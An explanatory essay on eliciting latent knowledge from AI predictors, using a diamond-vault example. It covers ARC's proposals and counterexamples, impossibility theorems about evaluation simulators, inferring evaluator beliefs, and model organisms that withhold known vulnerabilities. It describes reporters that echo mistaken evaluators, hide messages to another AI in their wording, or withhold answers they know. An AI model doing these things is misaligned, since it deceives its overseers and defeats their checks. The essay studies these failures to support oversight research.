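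A predictor could make correct forecasts in all three states by searching the log for one pattern, the removal of the diamond in front of a live camera, and forecasting a diamond whenever it doesn't find that pattern. Its later calculations could then treat S and F alike. Another predictor might work out whether there was a robbery and whether the feed is live, then combine the two. An overseer could detect the looped feed from that predictor's middle layers even if its last layer kept only the predicted picture. Both predictors make the same forecasts, so the developers can't tell from the forecasts which one they have trained.

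Christiano and colleagues mostly discuss a test case of the more helpful kind. Their predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, and it calculates probabilities for all of them before it forecasts the video. They argue that if it forecasts a diamond because the robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up in those probabilities. This argument relies on the tampering being what leads the predictor to its forecast. It is stronger when tampering has visible consequences later, such as when the loop runs out at 6 a.m. or a fake screen in front of the camera eventually rips.

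ARC also limits the problem to what the model knows. By its standard, a method fails only if the reporter gives an answer when the model unambiguously knows a better one. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. The fact should matter to the predictor's loss, and some feature of the predictor's calculations should track the fact and thereby lower the loss. In the case at hand, the predictor's output should also score much better in the real world than it would if the reporter's answer were true.

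We can apply that last test to F. Suppose the reporter's answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal. If this were true, the vault would be in S, and a forecast of a diamond would score just as well, so the sign of knowledge is absent. Now suppose its answer is that the feed is live. If the feed were live and the robbery still happened, the vault would be in L and the forecast would be badly wrong, so the sign is present. But if the feed were live and there were no robbery, the vault would be in S and the sign would be absent. ARC's list refers only to "some kind of counterfactual", without specifying which one to use.

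Christiano and colleagues offer these signs as strong evidence of knowledge, not as requirements for it, so the absence of one doesn't prove ignorance. But when one is absent, a reporter could miss a hidden robbery without clearly failing ARC's test.

### A missing distinction or an ambiguous label

A reporter might call a robbed vault safe because the predictor, like the frame representation, merges S and F. The best single answer after "diamond" is then "safe", which is also the human simulator's answer. The two reporters in the table are therefore indistinguishable, and better training of the reporter can't help.

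The predictor may instead separate S and F, while the training labels don't determine which reporter the developers get. All the information is present, and a reporter that used it would be right every time, but the direct translator scores no better than the simulator on any training label. A richer representation doesn't solve this, because the simulator can ignore the extra detail.

Better labels can rule out some inaccurate reporters, but not all of them. ARC considered having a trusted person operate the vault, loop the feed on purpose, and then label the night as a robbery. A reporter that simulated someone watching the footage would get this label wrong. But a reporter that simulated someone who checks for every trick people can think of would match all the operator's labels, and it could still miss a trick only the AI can think of. If AI assistants taught people more tricks, the reporter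 could simulate those better-informed people and still miss tricks they don't know.

### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses this worry as theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. In the paper's setup, an agent answers a question about some fact. An evaluator forms a best guess about the same fact from its own evidence, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

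An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes ARC's human simulator to any kind of evaluator. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible expected reward under each of a given set of changes to the environment.

The framework assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question names one variable, and that the agent isn't mistaken about its own inputs. This sets aside the possibility that a model may describe the world in concepts that don't match ours, which Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty.

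Under Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's inputs, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. For example, suppose the training nights include S, L and F with their usual probabilities, and the evaluators call F safe. The direct translator matches their verdict on 95% of nights and the simulator matches it on all of them, so an agent must copy the error to get full reward. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if evaluators mislabelled one night in ten at random, the truth would still be the best guess about their verdict.

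The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's result on causal world models. The proof also cites a result that assumes the agent's inputs determine the truth, though this isn't one of the theorem's stated conditions.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes, which lead to the same answers throughout training but different ones elsewhere. An agent with either goal earns full reward, so an indifferent method could produce either. In the vault example, this happens if developers train only on S and L and then use the reporter in F.

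Both proofs hold even when the agent's information is complete. Suppose the reporter reads a layer that identifies S, L and F without error, and so has zero deficiency relative to full knowledge. Both reporters are simple functions of that layer. If the agent's inputs instead merge S and F, then at the usual probabilities "safe" is the best guess about both the vault and the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator then makes no mistake as the theorems define it, so the theorems don't apply, but the robbery still goes unreported.

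Theorem 5.2 assumes much of what it concludes. A method counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the capable agents, and the proof adds that the simulator is one of them. The proof gives no estimate of how likely the method is to produce the simulator. A method that also favoured simple reporters, or inspected how a reporter reaches its answers, might not be indifferent.

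A reporter that is honest in this sense may still tell an overseer too little. When the noisy representation shows a flag, the reporter's honest best guess is still "safe", but an overseer for whom approving a theft is ten times as bad as halting a safe vault should halt. Friedl and colleagues chose to study plain assertions because language models usually make assertions rather than report probabilities.

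### Proposals that hide information from the reporter

One way to make training favour the translator over the simulator is to penalise something only the simulator needs. In its 2021 report, ARC considered penalising complexity, because a simulator has to contain a model of how people think. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor and the simulator needn't, so for a large enough predictor the penalty could favour the simulator.

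In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for other ideas. *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. Several would show the reporter less of the predictor's state. Because the simulator needs the forecast footage and the translator needs the facts behind it, hiding the parts of the state that encode the footage might stop only the simulator.

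Every restriction of this kind garbles the predictor's state, so it can't add information about the vault. It can help only if it reduces the simulator's accuracy more than the translator's.

One proposal trains a second model to compress the predictor's state into a short code. The code must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Developers can check the answers only against what people would say, so the code only has to predict people's answers, and the shortest code that does this keeps nothing else. People say "safe" in both S and F, so this code doesn't distinguish between them.

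In the vault example, the shorter code doesn't record whether the diamond is really gone. It records what people would say, which takes at least 0.29 bits a night on average because they say "robbed" only one night in 20. Recording whether the diamond is really gone takes at least 0.47 bits, because that happens one night in ten. If the training nights include only S and L, the two codes are equally short, and training doesn't determine whether F is grouped with S or with L.

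The Alignment Research Center describes a more general version in which people are uncertain. The compressor predicts the probability a person would assign to each set of answers, then uses the most efficient code for those probabilities. The resulting code copies the person's errors, and it can be much shorter than an honest code because it drops everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The rule against reconstructing the footage doesn't prevent this, since a few answers reveal little about a long video.

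It isn't clear that any network could compute such a code, because the most obvious method lists every possible world. ARC expected real compressors to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. Where they imitate people, the code can lose a distinction the predictor made, such as the one between S and F.

**Limiting the activations.** Other entrants proposed letting the reporter read only a few of the predictor's activations. If the reporter chooses which ones to read and is penalized for each, it can sometimes determine what people will believe before it has determined what is true. Suppose a robber loops the camera feed first and decides later whether to take the diamond. Once the loop is running, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber does, so the reporter can reduce its penalty by stopping there and answering "safe".

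Developers could instead fix in advance which activations the reporter reads for each question. But a predictor might store facts as a list, in whatever order it inferred them, so the answer about the loop would have no fixed location.

Researchers could also train many reporters, each on a random subset of activations, in the hope that some receive enough to translate what the model knows but too little to simulate what people would believe. This fails if people's beliefs are easier to recover than the truth. Suppose a reporter has a 50% chance of receiving each activation, independently, and any one of ten separate pairs is enough to work out what people would believe. The reporter receives at least one complete pair 94% of the time. If translation requires a different set of activations, nearly every reporter that receives that set can also simulate people.

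S and F produce the same footage, so the simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. A person who sees a diamond might put the chance of a hidden robbery at 1 in 19. The reporter can apply an arbitrary rule to the activations that makes it answer "robbed" on about one in 19 of the nights that show a diamond. The direct translator says "robbed" equally often on those nights. In both cases the activations fully determine the answers, and the answers carry about 0.30 bits of information about the activations. Only the translator's answers carry any information about whether the vault has been robbed. A standard transformer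 almost never gives two prompts the same activations, so a reporter would rarely lack a seed.

The most common type of winning proposal instead tried to reward useful information, by giving the reporter a higher reward when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its choice of words. If developers removed that freedom, it could hide them in answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this last possibility a substantial extra assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this possibility could defeat.

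All these counterexamples are hypothetical. ARC wanted a method that would work however training shaped the model, so it rejected any proposal for which it could describe one plausible failure. The counterexamples show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but they reveal little about how often a real reporter would go wrong.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach to mistaken feedback. If we know what an evaluator thought had happened, we can credit the rating to that event instead of the real one. For example, when a person praises a night in F, we would credit the praise to the diamond being safe, because that is what the person believed.

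They describe each event by a list of features, and each feature has a value to the evaluator that we don't know. The evaluator's rating and the true value of the event are

rating = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes) × (value of the feature)

true value = sum over features of (actual strength) × (value of the feature).

The vault needs three features. The lists below give their strengths in the order safe diamond, stolen diamond, looped feed.

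| State | Actual features | Features the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | +1 |
| L | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 |
| F | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | +1 |

We learn from S that a safe diamond is worth +1, and from L that a stolen one is worth −1. We learn nothing new from the rating of F, because the evaluator mistook F for S. The true value of F is −1 plus the value of a looped feed, which we can't learn from any of the ratings. If we guessed +5 for a looped feed, we would match every rating and conclude that a hidden robbery was the best possible outcome.

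Data from one more night can fix this. Suppose the evaluator sees a robbery on a night when the feed is obviously looped, perhaps because the clock in the picture jumps backwards, and rates that night −1.5. A looped feed must then be worth −0.5, so the true value of F is −1.5. This holds even if the evaluator still calls F safe.

In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the feature values that leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some event. It disappears if the actual feature list of every possible event is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believes on some occasion. This condition is also necessary if the feature values could be anything. Prior knowledge about the values can make up for missing observations. In the vault example, we would not need the extra night if we already knew that the evaluator disliked a loop exactly half as much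 as a theft.

Lang and Forré give a similar example with software. A reviewer rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. A scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities then fits all the ratings. After the reviewer rates a fifth piece, whose vulnerability is easy to see, only the correct scoring rule fits.

This avoids Theorem 5.1 because nobody rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's verdict. But it requires someone to know the actual features of each event. To correct the rating of F, they have to know that F contains a theft, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

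Lang and Forré suggest getting these features from the activations of a very capable model. The model's concepts can differ from the evaluator's, as long as there is one linear map that could turn its features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. Nobody has to find this map. A model that meets this condition "covers" the evaluator's beliefs. It leaves at least as much ambiguity as an exact account of those beliefs would, but if it leaves none, the inferred values are correct.

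Developers would fit a linear probe to predict the evaluator's ratings from activations that reflect the evaluator's limited understanding, then apply it to activations that reflect the whole event. In the vault example, they could fit the probe on activations from the camera frames alone and apply it to activations from the frames and the log together. If the evaluator has the same data as the model but understands less of it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They present these ideas as preliminary and haven't tested them.

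The proposal makes three strong assumptions about the representation. The activations must separate S from F, and the evaluator's concepts must be linear functions of the activations, which injectivity doesn't guarantee. Finally, the activations that reflect the evaluator's view must span those that reflect whole events, which requires the evaluator to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If no evaluator ever recognised a form of tampering, its value would be undetermined, however well the model represented it.

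### Test models that still know the answer

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model that withholds something they can check. They usually build one, called a model organism. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier examples. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models, whose behaviour depends on a cue in the prompt. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used a set of dishonest models to compare methods for making models honest and detecting lies. In the same year, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain another model's activations.

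Finke and colleagues argue that a good test model must retain the knowledge it withholds. Training a model to hide an answer might also make it lose the answer. In the vault, a model trained to say "live" every night might stop computing whether the feed is looped. If its activations then no longer distinguished S from F, no elicitation method could succeed, and researchers would learn nothing about a method from its failure.

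Partial failures are just as hard to interpret. The share of hidden answers that a method recovers is the share the model has retained, multiplied by the method's success rate on those. A method that recovers 8% may have an 8% success rate on a model that has retained everything, or an 80% success rate on a model that has retained only a tenth. Researchers can't tell which without separate evidence of what the model has retained.

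Finke and colleagues tested this with a model that looks for security vulnerabilities in code. A weaker model serves as the overseer, and the hard items are mostly vulnerabilities that the original model finds and the weaker one misses. The original model found 71.2% of the hard items in the test set. When simply asked, the model organism built from it reported none of them. But it correctly identified them in its private written reasoning about as often as the original model did, with any difference within the margin of error. The knowledge was therefore present on the runs in which the model withheld it, so researchers can't blame a failed elicitation attempt on lost knowledge.

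This check works only for models that write down what they know. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to one of the other test models, which can probably still find vulnerabilities but doesn't always spell them out. They also expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without putting it into words. Researchers would then have to look for the withheld answer in the activations, where a failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.
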